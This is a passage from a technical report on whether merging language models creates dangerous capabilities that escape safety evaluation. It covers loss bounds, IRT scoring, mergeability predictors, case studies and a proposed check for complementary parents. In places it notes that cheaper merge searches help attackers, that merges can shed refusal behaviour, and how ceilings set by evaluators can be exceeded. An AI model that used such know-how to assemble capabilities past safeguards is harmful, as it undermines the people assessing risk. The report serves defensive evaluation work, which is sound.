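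The merged model's loss can fall below the interpolated loss by at most the last term. This term is zero at either parent and largest for an even blend, where it equals $\beta D^2/8$. The first section gave the same limit for plain averaging, with $K$ in place of $\beta$. Doubling the distance between the parents quadruples the term.

Suppose the parents' losses are 2.0 and 2.4, the squared distance between them is 4, and $\beta$ is 0.5. An even blend has an interpolated loss of 2.2, and merging can improve on that by at most 0.25, so its loss is at least 1.95. The lowest loss the formula allows for any blend of the two is 1.91, when the better parent makes up 70% of the blend. This would limit the merged model's capability to slightly above the better parent's. If $\beta$ were 5, the formula would allow a loss of about −0.3, which would rule out nothing because this kind of loss can't be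 negative.

In practice, $\beta$ is as hard to measure as $K$. A tester can estimate the curvature at a few points, but the guarantee depends on its highest value anywhere on the line. Measuring the loss at many points would help, but the tester would have to build a merge at each one, and could then test those merges directly for dangerous capabilities.

Even a reliable limit on loss would be of little use for predicting success at a dangerous task. Language models generate text in small units called tokens, and the usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token. The chance of writing one particular answer of 100 tokens is therefore $e^{-100\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on that answer. Lowering the loss from 0.05 to 0.02 raises this chance about twenty times, from 0.7% to 13.5%. Real tasks have many acceptable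 answers, which makes the relationship between loss and success even harder to calculate.

Many recipes, including TIES, SLERP, DARE and Akiba and colleagues' layer-by-layer search, also produce merged weights that are not on the line. In the earlier example with three weights, TIES took the first and third weights from parent A and the second from parent B, which no single value of $\lambda$ can do. The derivation extends to ordinary weighted averages of several parents, but a limit covering all these recipes would need a bound on curvature across a much larger region.

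### Estimating a merge's ability from a few answers

Another approach models success on individual questions directly. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE3*, developed it for the cheaper evolutionary search that Crisostomi also describes. They used item response theory, a statistical method for designing and scoring exams such as the SAT. It gives each model $m$ a list of abilities $\gamma_m$, here fifteen numbers, and each question $i$ a list of the abilities it requires, $a_i$, and a difficulty $b_i$. The probability of a correct answer is

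$$P_{im} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{im}}}, \qquad z_{im} = a_i^{\top}\gamma_m - b_i$$

The number $z_{im}$ is called the logit. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of success, 2 means 88%, and −2 means 12%.

Mencattini and colleagues estimated what each question requires from the results of many models on a public leaderboard. They then ran the parents on the full test to estimate the parents' abilities. Their central assumption is that a merge's abilities are a linear combination of its parents' abilities:

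$$\gamma_{\text{merge}} = \sum_j w_j\,\gamma_j$$

To find the weights $w_j$, they built the merge, gave it a small random sample of questions, often only 20, and chose the weights that made its answers most likely. The final estimate combines the merge's actual results on the sample with predictions for all the other questions. The method therefore shortens the testing of a merge that already exists. A forecast made before the merge exists would need another source for the weights.

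The estimates are fairly accurate on harmless skills. Crisostomi tested the best version on public merges and reports average errors from 1.8 percentage points on a common-sense test to 5.7 points on school mathematics. But such averages are a poor check for new skills, because an unexpected ability that affected five questions out of a thousand would change a merge's total score by only half a point.

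Estimates that take less computation also make it easier for anyone who wants a dangerous merge to find one. Mencattini and colleagues calculated that testing 1,000 merges on 1,000 mathematics questions each would take 62 days on one consumer graphics card. With 20 questions per merge, they could search through 175 merges in about ten hours. The resulting merge scored 34% on Japanese mathematics problems, compared with 49% for a merge from the full search. With 100 questions per merge, the search took 21 hours and the merge scored 42%.

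### What the linear assumption rules out

If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the difficulty terms combine neatly, and the merge's logit on each question is a weighted average of its parents' logits:

$$z_{i,\text{merge}} = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij} \le \max_j z_{ij}$$

Because a higher logit always means a higher probability, the merge's predicted chance of success on any question is no higher than that of the parent that does best on that question. If every parent would almost certainly get a question wrong, the forecast is that the merge almost certainly would too. A danger assessment needs a ceiling like this, but this one follows from an assumption that leaves no room for new skills, so it isn't evidence that merging doesn't produce them.

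A merged model's total score can still exceed every parent's. On an invented two-question test, parent A's logits for a correct answer are 6 and −2, and parent B's are −2 and 6. An even blend of their abilities has a logit of 2 on both questions, so its expected score is about 1.8 out of 2, compared with about 1.1 for each parent.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 99.8% | 11.9% | 55.8% |
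| Parent B | 11.9% | 99.8% | 55.8% |
| Merge, equal weights | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The merge averages about 88%, up from the parents' 56%, although it does worse on each question than the better parent. The average rises because each parent's logit is further above zero on the question it does well on than below zero on the other. If the logits were 2 and −6 for one parent and −6 and 2 for the other, the same blending would lower the average from 44% to 12%. So a merge's total score can fall outside the range of its parents' scores even if its abilities lie exactly between theirs.

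This gives evaluators another reason to set ceilings question by question. It is also a reason to sample several answers to each question and estimate how likely each parent is to answer correctly, since a single answer doesn't show whether the parent was close to the other result. With weights of this kind, the merge's predicted average can never exceed the average of the best parent's probability on each question, which is 99.8% in the table. The merge may fall well short of that limit because the same weights apply to every question, and in this example no blend does better than 88.1%. Mencattini and colleagues also produced merges that outscored every parent, but total scores alone can't show whether such a gain came from this kind of averaging or from something new.

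This whole argument depends on the weights being non-negative and summing to one. Mencattini and colleagues call them "interpolation coefficients", which suggests such a restriction, but neither they nor Crisostomi state one; they say only that they fit the weights to the merge's answers. Without the restriction, the model can predict that a merge will probably succeed on a question both parents would probably fail. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 3, and each parent's abilities contribute 2 towards answering it. Each parent's logit is then −1, a 27% chance of success. If both weights are 1, the contributions add up to 4, so the merge's logit is +1 and its chance of success is 73%. Task arithmetic with full-strength coefficients adds weight changes in a similar way, so a ceiling that relies on this restriction would be hardest to defend for that kind of recipe.

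### Predicting which pairs will merge well

Two parents' weights, and the ways they respond to the same inputs, might show how much the parents will interfere with each other, which test scores do not. *Demystifying Mergeability*, cited in the first section for its correlations of about 0.45 to 0.70, fine-tuned one model for each of 20 image-classification tasks and merged all 190 possible pairs with each of five methods. It repeated the experiment with two versions of a base model that has about 86 million parameters, far fewer than the language models discussed above.

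Some of the 28 measures compare the parents' task vectors, for example by the angle or distance between them. Others compare the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer, or the parents' internal activity when both process the same images. The remaining measures compare gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to small changes in a model's weights or inputs. Ten example images per task were enough to calculate the activity and gradient measures.

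A linear formula then combined the measures into one score for each pair. For each of the 20 tasks in turn, the researchers fitted the formula to the pairs that did not involve that task, then compared its scores with the actual results for the pairs that did. This is a more realistic check than setting aside pairs at random, because an evaluator will often face a specialist that nobody has merged before.

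The gradient measures were the most consistent predictor. Pairs whose gradients were far apart merged worse under all five methods and with both base models. Removing the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 for one base model and 0.13 for the other, more than removing any other group of measures. The distance between task vectors had a weaker effect in the same direction. An evaluator who has both parents but no example data can calculate that distance but not the gradients.

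Other signals depended on the merging method. Plain averaging and DARE had the same five most important measures, but task arithmetic and TIES shared a different set, and some measures that predicted success under one method predicted failure under another. Task arithmetic and TIES were also the least predictable, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.46 on one of the base models, compared with 0.59 for plain averaging. The evidence is therefore weakest for two popular methods that evaluators will often encounter.

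The results bear on a disagreement about whether mergeability is a property of a single model. According to *Demystifying Mergeability*, Rahamim and colleagues (2026) treat it as one. They merge a model with random partners, measure how well it does, and conclude that a model that merges well with some partners will tend to merge well with others. They think the main cause is how much the base model already knew about the task. *Demystifying Mergeability* objects that they studied only LoRA adapters and relied mainly on one merging method, and argues that success also depends on the partner and the method.

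Both can be partly right. Some models may merge better than others on average, while the result for any particular pair still varies a lot. Averaging over random partners hides that variation. A developer about to publish a model's weights could estimate its mergeability by merging it with a sample of partners, but if mergeability depends heavily on the partner, the estimate may fail for a partner that someone trains after release. Crisostomi concludes that the field still lacks a mergeability score that takes little compute and works across different architectures and kinds of data.

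### A ranking, not a ceiling

The researchers fitted their formula to maximize correlation, which depends on whether the formula puts pairs in the right order, not on the size of its numbers. When they instead fitted it to predict the actual accuracies, the average correlation on new tasks fell to about 0.15. The better version's scores therefore rank pairs but do not estimate how well a merge will do.

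Ranking merges by predicted retention helps an evaluator who can test only a few of them. Suppose retention varies across merges with a standard deviation of five percentage points, predicted and actual retention have a correlation of 0.6, and both are normally distributed. The tenth of merges with the highest predictions would then retain about 5.3 points more than average. A perfect ranking would raise that to 8.8 points, and choosing at random would give no expected gain.

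It does much less to limit the worst case. Even with the scores converted into percentages, the actual results would vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of four points, only a fifth less than before. Among a thousand merges, the one that most exceeded its prediction would probably do so by about 13 points. The correlation also varied between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the ranking could be much less reliable for a new specialist than it was on average.

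The scores also measure only whether a merge keeps skills that its parents already had. For each pair, the researchers divided the merge's accuracy on each parent's own task by that parent's accuracy, and averaged the two ratios. They did not test the merges on a task that requires both skills. If merging a pair combined two harmless skills into a dangerous one, the pair's score would be no higher for it, so a low score would not rule out such a combination.

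High predicted retention is a reason to test a merge early if the parent has a dangerous skill, but if the parent's main contribution is refusing harmful requests, the reason to test early is low predicted retention. In that case, the merge could have the other parent's knowledge and few of the refusals. An evaluator who ranked all merges by a single mergeability score would put some of the merges that could lose refusals near the bottom of the list.

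## Checking for skills that only the merge has

A merged model can beat every parent at a task without gaining any new skill. Suppose a task requires two independent steps. Parent A succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and at the second with probability 0.1, and parent B's probabilities are reversed. Each parent completes 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of tasks. A merge whose probability of success at each step is the average of its parents', 0.5, completes 25%.

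The merge scores between its parents on both steps here, as usually forecast. But on the whole task it scores nearly three times as high as its best parent, whose score was supposed to be the ceiling. This can happen with any composite task, meaning one that requires two or more distinct skills.

If the parents' probabilities are $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$, the average merge beats them both by

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 - ab = \left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$$

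The gain is largest when the parents are very lopsided. It is 16 percentage points when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but only one point when they are 0.6 and 0.4. Merging very lopsided parents can also destroy a lot of skill before the ceiling becomes safe. A merge that kept only a third of each parent's main skill, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3, would still complete 9% of tasks, as many as either parent. With more steps, the parents and the merge all complete fewer tasks, but the merge's relative advantage grows. If a task had three steps and each of three parents were good at a different one, each parent would complete 0.9% of tasks and the average merge 4.9%, more than five times as many. The gain would be four percentage points instead of 16.

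### The Japanese mathematics merge

The best-known real example comes from Akiba and colleagues, who wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They merged three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Shisa Gamma specialised in Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel specialised in mathematics in English.

The test was 250 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was correct and the model had written its reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese model scored 9.6%, WizardMath 18.4%, Abel 30.0% and the merge 52.0%. With 250 problems, the merge's score has a standard error of about three points, so chance can't explain its 22-point lead over Abel.

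The result depended heavily on the recipe, however.

| Model | Score on the Japanese mathematics test |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the base model | 2.0% |
| Best of the three parents | 30.0% |
| TIES merge, untuned | 4.4% |
| DARE and TIES merge, untuned | 35.2% |
| DARE and TIES merge, after a search of 1,000 trials | 52.0% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the search problems | 43.2% |

Akiba and colleagues took the settings for the untuned merges from a popular tutorial. An evaluator who built only the untuned TIES merge would have concluded that these parents were a poor match. The untuned merge that combined DARE and TIES beat the best parent by only 13 problems out of 250, which could be chance. Most of the gain came from the search, which adjusted just two settings per parent and scored each candidate on 1,069 other translated problems. None of these problems were in the test, so choosing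 the highest-scoring of a thousand merges did not inflate the 52.0% test score.

Someone with 1,069 suitable problems could also use them for training. Akiba and colleagues fine-tuned each parent on the same problems, and the best result was 43.2%, from WizardMath with an adapter. This comparison is useful for judging risk because anyone who can merge open weights can also fine-tune them. Compared with the best fine-tuned parent, the merge added about 9 points rather than 22.

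The finding also held for other choices of parents. Replacing WizardMath with another mathematics model gave a merge that scored 52.4%. Merging two 13-billion-parameter models that scored 13.2% and 8.0% produced a model that scored 31.2%. Akiba and colleagues also added up to eight irrelevant models, such as ones specialised in German or biomedicine, to the original three. With all eight, the search still found a merge that scored 40.8%, so an attacker might not need to know exactly which parents to combine.

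### New skill, or two conditions at once?

The test required both correct mathematics and Japanese text, so each parent could fail for lack of either. WizardMath scores 83.2% on the English test from which the 250 problems came. If it can do the mathematics in about 83% of them, its score of 18.4% implies that it met the Japanese requirement only about 22% of the time (18.4 divided by 83.2). A merged model that kept all of WizardMath's mathematical ability would need to meet the Japanese requirement 62.5% of the time to score 52%. It could do that without being better at mathematics than WizardMath or better at Japanese than the Japanese model.

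Two other results suggest that much of the gain was of this kind. Akiba and colleagues also ran the Japanese problems under a different protocol, which, among other changes, showed the models worked examples first. The parents then scored 29.6%, 38.8% and 28.0%, and the merge scored 50.0%, so its lead over the best parent fell from 22 points to about 11. They also looked at problems that one of their 13-billion-parameter models solved and its mathematics parent did not. In some cases the parent had reasoned correctly but in English, and in others it had misunderstood the Japanese or reasoned incorrectly. They had built this model by stacking layers instead of blending weights, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about the 52% merge.

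Some answers are harder to explain as a change of language. One problem required knowing that the Japanese festival of Setsubun falls on the day before the start of spring. Only the merged model got it right, and WizardMath failed even when given the question in English. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows why the distinction matters for risk. If the steps of a task can be separated, a user doesn't need a merge. They could use parent A for the first step and parent B for the second, which in the opening example would succeed 81% of the time, far more often than the merge. Merging adds the most when a task mixes the skills so closely that a user can't split it between the parents.

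Whether the skill is new makes little difference to the ceiling an evaluator sets. The merge solved several problems that all three parents had failed, so even a ceiling set question by question would have been too low. A ceiling on each component would have held, since the merge's 52% is well below WizardMath's 83.2% in English.

### Skills inherited from an older model

A skill that seems new in a merge can also come from an ancestor earlier than its parents. On JAQKET, a set of Japanese quiz questions, the merge scored 77.7%, while its parents scored at most 69.0% and the Mistral base scored 69.8%. This looks like a clear case of a merge exceeding its parents on a single skill.

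But the Japanese parent is a fine-tuned version of an earlier Japanese model, which scored 89.5% according to Akiba and colleagues. The fine-tuning probably made the answers harder to draw out, and merging brought some of them back. If the evaluator had included the older model when setting the ceiling, 77.7% would not have exceeded it. This doesn't explain the result on the mathematics problems, because the older model scored only 20.8% on them.

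### Combining mathematics and coding

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, tested several pairs of skills. For one pair, they trained one adapter on mathematics problems and another on coding, both for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. They tested the models on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers. Each model had to write a short Python program that would calculate the answer, so it needed to understand the problem and write working code.

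| Model | GSM-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.91% |
| Coding adapter | 8.04% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.18% |
| One adapter trained on both sets of data | 18.8% |
| Merge of the two adapters | 21.11% |

Three runs with different random seeds averaged 21.63%, with a spread of about one percentage point. The merge also did better than a model trained on both datasets together, which is the obvious alternative for someone who has the data. Part of that advantage came from format, since the jointly trained model sometimes failed to write a program, while the merges wrote one in over 99% of cases.

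This merge involved a little training. Prabhakar and colleagues kept both adapters fixed but learned how much weight to give each one in every layer, using about 5% of the training data. Giving both adapters a weight of one half in every layer worked less well.

They argue that the merge solved at least 5% of the problems that neither parent could solve. The coding adapter added 2.13 points to the base model's score and the mathematics adapter added 8.27, so together the parents solved at most 5.91 + 2.13 + 8.27 = 16.31% of the problems. The merge solved 21.11%, so at least 4.8% of all the problems, or about 63, were solved by the merge but by neither parent.

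The argument assumes that both adapters still solve every problem the base model could. Prabhakar and colleagues state this assumption, but it may not hold, because fine-tuning often makes a model forget things. Without it, the two parents could together have solved up to 14.18 + 8.04 = 22.22% of the problems, which is more than the merge did. They would reach that total only if they solved none of the same problems, which is unlikely for two versions of the same model. So the merge probably solved some problems that both parents failed, but we would have to compare individual answers to know how many.

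The results for other pairs were less clear:

- **Instructions and a textbook.** The task was to answer questions about a biology chapter without seeing it. An adapter trained to follow instructions scored 43%, and training on both kinds of data raised this to 54%. On a harder test about the rules of a game, the merge beat joint training and most other merging methods, but models that could look up the rules did better.
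- **Reading comprehension and biomedicine.** GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the merge's answers to those of both parents and of the jointly trained model. But on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, the merge scored lowest, at 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the reading adapter. Prabhakar and colleagues consider this measure unreliable because the reference answers are long.
- **Two prompt formats.** They trained adapters on differently formatted versions of one task and tested the merges on new formats. One pair merged well, one gave mixed results and one failed. When they merged three adapters, every merging method did worse than joint training.

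The last result is a reason for caution about the three-step example above. There, the merge's relative advantage grows as tasks need more steps and more specialists, but in practice each added parent can also increase interference.

### Counting questions that every parent failed

A more direct test for new skills takes the questions that all the parents got wrong and counts how many the merge gets right. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, did this with ten adapters for Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They called their method MERGEvolve and interpreted the results as capabilities that the original models lacked.

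| Test | Share of all-failed questions solved | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-C, school science | 13.95% | about 25% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 9.46% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 7.81% | about 10% |
| DROP, reading with calculation | 6.32% | close to 0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 2.26% | close to 0 |

The final model did worse than random guessing on the first three tests, which are all multiple choice. The list contains only questions that its parents got wrong, and a related model will tend to repeat their mistakes, so these scores don't show that it was worse than its parents. They aren't evidence of new skills either, because a model that learned nothing and merely changed some of its answers could get the same scores.

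Luck might explain the results on DROP and MATH, although guessing can't, because the model has to produce its own answer. Suppose ten parents and a merge each have an independent 5% chance of solving each question of a certain kind. All ten parents will fail about 60% of these questions, and the merge will solve 5% of those, even though it is no better than the parents. The numbers are also small. The best parent solved 14.3% of the 1,000 MATH questions, so all ten failed at most 857, and 2.26% of 857 is about 19 questions.

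An evaluator could check for this by training an eleventh adapter the same way and counting how many of the questions that every parent failed it solves. The evaluator could also give each parent many attempts, but a parent that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence).

After combining the adapters, MERGEvolve also adds random noise to the weights, scores the resulting models on 200 validation questions, and shifts the weights towards the noise that improved the score. It repeats this search ten times. The final model can therefore contain changes that came from none of the parents. On DROP it scored 37.0%, compared with 30.4% for the best parent and 22.6% for a weighted average of the adapters without the search.

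It isn't even clear how much merging took place. Wang and colleagues report scaling the adapters' changes by 0.00001. If they used this value in the merging step, as their formula implies, the search started from something almost identical to the base model, and the gains would be weak evidence of what merging can do.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old and small. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and a natural use of merging is to combine this ability with a specialist model's knowledge.

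Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, merged two models of 70 billion parameters each. One parent, Typhoon2, specialised in Thai. The other, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, solved harder problems but rarely answered in Thai. Merging the two directly worked poorly, so they first fine-tuned Typhoon2 on about 24,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, and then merged the result with the reasoning model.

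Separate tests measured mathematics and language. Multiplying the two scores gives a rough estimate of how often each model would both solve a problem and answer in Thai.

| Model | Mathematics problems in Thai | Answers in Thai | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2 | 60.9% | 98.8% | 60% |
| Reasoning model | 78.7% | 19.0% | 15% |
| Direct merge of these two | 67.9% | 90.8% | 62% |
| Typhoon2 after fine-tuning | 67.9% | 98.6% | 67% |
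| Merge of fine-tuned Typhoon2 and reasoning model | 83.5% | 96.0% | 80% |

The direct merge scored between its parents on both measures, and the estimated product of its two scores barely exceeded Typhoon2's. The final merge did much better than either model that went into it. The products are estimates because Pipatanakul and colleagues measured the language of the answers on general instructions instead of mathematics problems. But the pattern is the same as in the Japanese case, and these models are ten times larger. The same procedure also worked with a second model specialised in Southeast Asian languages.

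The result shows a limit of testing only released models. The fine-tuning cost about $120 in computing and was mainly meant to make one parent easier to merge with the other. A developer who tried only the direct merge would have underestimated what the two models could do when merged after fine-tuning. The original models' scores would still have been a warning, since one was good at reasoning and the other at Thai.

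Combining reasoning with medical knowledge was less successful. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a biomedical one. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the biomedical parent scored 54.5% and the reasoning parent 30.2%. The merge made with task arithmetic scored 33.3%. The one made with TIES scored 30.8% and could barely do school mathematics.

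Yang and colleagues then developed a recipe for merging reasoning models. They found that reasoning depends largely on weights that can change with little effect on the model's loss, while specialist knowledge depends on weights that affect it more. Their recipe takes a different set of weights from each parent and leaves out any that are important to both. It raised the MedQA score to 48.0%, still below the biomedical parent's score. On MMLU the merge scored 73.5%, two points above its better parent, and a merge made by a different method beat both parents by about five points on another medical test, PubMedQA.

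The best merge scored lower than the specialist on MedQA, even though the parents looked complementary for medical exams, which require both knowledge and reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about similar combinations of dangerous skills. But the new recipe recovered much of the performance that standard recipes lost, so a poor result with today's recipes doesn't show that a pair of parents is safe.

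There is little evidence for still larger models. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes a merge of two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models that combined the reasoning of one with the shorter answers of the other. The aim was to reduce the compute needed for reasoning, not to solve tasks that neither parent could. The paper also mentions an earlier TIES merge of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics and coding models that beat both parents on reasoning tests.

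Many dangerous tasks require a long series of actions, but there is little evidence on how merging affects such tasks. *LatentSkill* (2026) merged two adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model that acts in a simulated household. One adapter contained instructions for examining an object under a lamp, and the other for picking up objects and moving them. On 31 tasks of the first kind, the model succeeded 21 times with one adapter alone and 19 times with the other. Adding the adapters together gave 20 successes. A more careful merge, which included the instructions common to both skills only once, gave 25: the same 21 as the better adapter, plus four more. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all be gains one time in sixteen, so this result is suggestive at best.

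### A check for complementary parents

These results suggest a check that an evaluator can do before building any merges. The evaluator first lists the dangerous composite tasks and breaks each one into the skills it needs, such as specialist knowledge, coding and carrying out a long plan. The evaluator then scores every parent on every skill, with refusals removed. The list of parents should include the base model and any other ancestors, since the JAQKET result shows that a merge can recover an ancestor's skills.

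Write $p_{ij}$ for the score of parent $i$ on skill $j$. If the skills are independent, the best any single parent can do is the first quantity below, and a merge that kept the best available version of every skill would reach the second:

$$\text{best parent} = \max_i \prod_j p_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{combined limit} = \prod_j \max_i p_{ij}$$

Pairs with a large gap between the two numbers are complementary. In an invented example, parent A scores 80% on knowledge and 10% on planning, B scores 15% and 70%, C scores 60% and 50%, and D scores 75% and 15%.

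| Pair | Best parent | Merge with average skills | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11% | 19% | 56% |
| A and C | 30% | 21% | 40% |
| A and D | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| B and C | 30% | 23% | 42% |
| B and D | 11% | 19% | 53% |
| C and D | 30% | 22% | 38% |

The evaluator should flag A with B and B with D, the pairs with the two highest limits. An ordinary test of the whole task would instead have drawn attention to C, the most capable parent, and made A, B and D look nearly harmless.

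The check needs relatively few tests because the number of tests grows with the number of parents, not the number of pairs. A hundred parents form 4,950 pairs, and someone could merge each pair by many recipes, but scoring all the parents on five skills takes only 500 tests. For a merge of three or more parents, the evaluator uses the highest score that any of the parents got on each skill.

A merge can score above the combined limit. As with knowledge and compliance, the limit can be higher if the skills aren't independent, up to 70% for A and B instead of 56%. It also needs a margin, because merges sometimes score slightly above their best parent on a single skill. Where possible, the evaluator should also test the parents on the whole task, because multiplying their component scores may give a poor estimate. The check may also miss a dangerous pair if the list of skills leaves out something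 important.

The check will also raise many false alarms. It would have flagged the Japanese and mathematics models, but one of the recipes that Akiba and colleagues tried produced a merge that scored only 4.4%. Some skills that look complementary don't combine at all. For example, merges have failed to chain two separately learned facts, and to use an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's internal activity) on a new specialist. The evidence for the check also comes from harmless skills, mostly in models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, and none of these studies tested a merge on a dangerous composite task. A flag is therefore a reason to build the merge with several recipes, including a tuned one, and test it on the whole task.

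## Telling which skills will not combine

A check for complementary parents would raise fewer false alarms if an evaluator could tell which pairs will fail to combine. The clearest failures come from two kinds of experiment. In one, adapters learned separate facts, and the combined adapters had to chain them. In the other, adapters learned separate ways of reading a model's internal activity, and the combined adapters had to find a hidden word.

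### Chaining two facts

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on who lives where, then combined the two and asked where someone's spouse lives. Each dataset had 100 pairs of linked facts, all false or invented so no model could already know the answers. Some versions used made-up names, and one used real people, with "facts" such as Barack Obama being married to Madonna.

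The adapters were combined in two ways, by plain averaging and by Arrow routing. Only averaging produces a merged model, because Arrow routing keeps the adapters separate and sets how much of each to use as the model processes its input. On six models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, averaging scored between 0% and 7.8% and routing between 0% and 8.8%, even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

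Merging doesn't seem to be the main cause of this problem. When Chen and colleagues trained a single adapter on both sets of facts, it scored only 0% to 10.9%. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, also found the problem without merging anything. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. The models learned the individual facts and could usually answer a two-step question if they wrote out the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

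### What happens when two stored facts are added

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about a very simple one-layer language model in which fine-tuning changes only the output matrix $W$. The model's answer to a prompt $p$ is $W\phi(p)$, where $\phi(p)$ is the internal activity that $p$ produces. The symbol $i_y$ denotes an output that names only $y$.

Suppose one adapter changes Ann's spouse from Carl to Ben, and another changes Ben's home from Oslo to Paris. Let $\phi_1$ be the activity for the prompt "Ann, spouse" and $\phi_2$ the activity for "Ben, home". The smallest changes that store the two facts are

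$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{(i_{\text{Ben}} - i_{\text{Carl}})\,\phi_1^{\top}}{\lVert \phi_1 \rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \frac{(i_{\text{Paris}} - i_{\text{Oslo}})\,\phi_2^{\top}}{\lVert \phi_2 \rVert^2}$$

Applying $\Delta W_1$ to $\phi_1$ gives exactly $i_{\text{Ben}} - i_{\text{Carl}}$, which replaces Carl with Ben. Now ask the merge about "Ann, spouse, home", and call the resulting activity $\psi$. Together the adapters contribute

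$$(\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\,\psi = c_1\,(i_{\text{Ben}} - i_{\text{Carl}}) + c_2\,(i_{\text{Paris}} - i_{\text{Oslo}}), \qquad c_k = \frac{\phi_k^{\top}\psi}{\lVert \phi_k \rVert^2}$$

The number $c_k$ measures how much the question's activity overlaps with the activity for the prompt that adapter $k$ learned. The question partly resembles both prompts, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both nonzero and the output shifts towards both Ben and Paris, although only Paris is correct. If $c_1$ were 0.6 and $c_2$ were 0.5, the model might answer with a person instead of a city.

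Giving the second adapter more weight would fix this answer but would not work in general. Suppose the adapters also store that Eve's spouse is Dan and that Dan lives in Rome. A question about the home of Ann's spouse names neither Ben nor Dan, so it matches the stored entries for their homes equally well, and the second adapter pushes the output equally towards Paris and Rome. The correct answer is $r_2(r_1(x))$, where $r_1$ gives a person's spouse and $r_2$ gives a person's home. Adding the adapters' changes mixes the results of the two lookups without using the result of one as the input to the other.

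The formal theorem covers only one fact per adapter, and the extension to more facts is less rigorous. A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes a model with a single layer. Such a model's failure is unsurprising because it has no later layer in which to look up Ben's home after finding Ben, but large models have dozens of layers. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that writes out its reasoning, because once the model has written "Ben", finding his home takes only one step.

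Extra layers alone do not solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer models from scratch on artificial facts and some two-step questions. The models could answer a new two-step question if they had practised its second fact as the second step of another question, but they stayed near chance if they had seen that fact only on its own. The lower layers found the intermediate answer correctly, but for facts seen only on their own, the upper layers had learned only to output an answer that the lower layers had already found, not to look one up.

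### Worked examples help, but mainly with routing

Chen and colleagues then gave both adapters extra training in combining the facts. For the test on real people, they added single facts about invented people, along with worked examples that named a person's spouse, said where the spouse lived and then gave the answer. None of this revealed the answers to the test questions. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the six models.

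| Extra training for the adapters | Averaging | Routing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9–7.8% | 1–8.8% |
| Single facts and worked examples, both adapters | 2–14.7% | 73.5–95.1% |
| The same, but with answers only and no written steps | 1–6.9% | 1–11.8% |
| Single facts and worked examples, marriage adapter only | 2–6.1% | 8.8–12.7% |
| Single facts and worked examples, home adapter only | 2–6.9% | 10.8–35.3% |
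| Worked examples without the single facts, both adapters | 2.9–11.8% | 40.2–87.3% |
| Examples with partly different relations, both adapters | 2–7.8% | 43.1–92.2% |

With routing, both adapters needed examples that showed the written steps, but the examples did not have to match the test exactly. In the last row, one adapter practised finding where someone's spouse studied, and the other practised finding where someone's child lived.

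The results also depended on the kind of model. When the examples were about real people and the test was about invented ones, routing scored only 5% to 11% on three ordinary Qwen models, but 42% to 65% on three models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length.

However, the high scores are not evidence about merges, because averaging never scored above 15% in the table. Routing can use mostly the marriage adapter for one sentence and mostly the home adapter for the next, while averaging always weakens both. The averaging method may also have caused much of the drop in scores. Chen and colleagues averaged the adapters' thin matrices before multiplying them together, instead of averaging the products. With two adapters weighted at one half each, the result contains only a quarter of each adapter's own change, plus cross-terms that mix matrices from both.

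Averaging the adapters weakened recall even of facts that needed no combining. A third adapter, trained directly on where each person's spouse lives, scored 100% alone, but averaging it with the other two lowered the score to between 2% and 57%. The low scores on two-step questions may therefore be partly due to averaging erasing facts, rather than to the merged model being unable to chain them. Testing the merged model on the single facts would help distinguish the two explanations.

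### Finding a hidden word

The other failure involves activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, or activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) record a model's activations while it processes some text and insert them into the oracle alongside a question in plain English. One of their tests uses models that each give hints about a secret word but never say it, and the oracle has to name the word from the activations.

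Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, asked whether merging two oracle adapters that mostly lacked this ability could produce it. One parent had learned to classify activations, for example by whether the text was positive. The other had learned to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions. They compared the merge with a third adapter trained on both tasks. None of the three adapters had trained on the guessing game.

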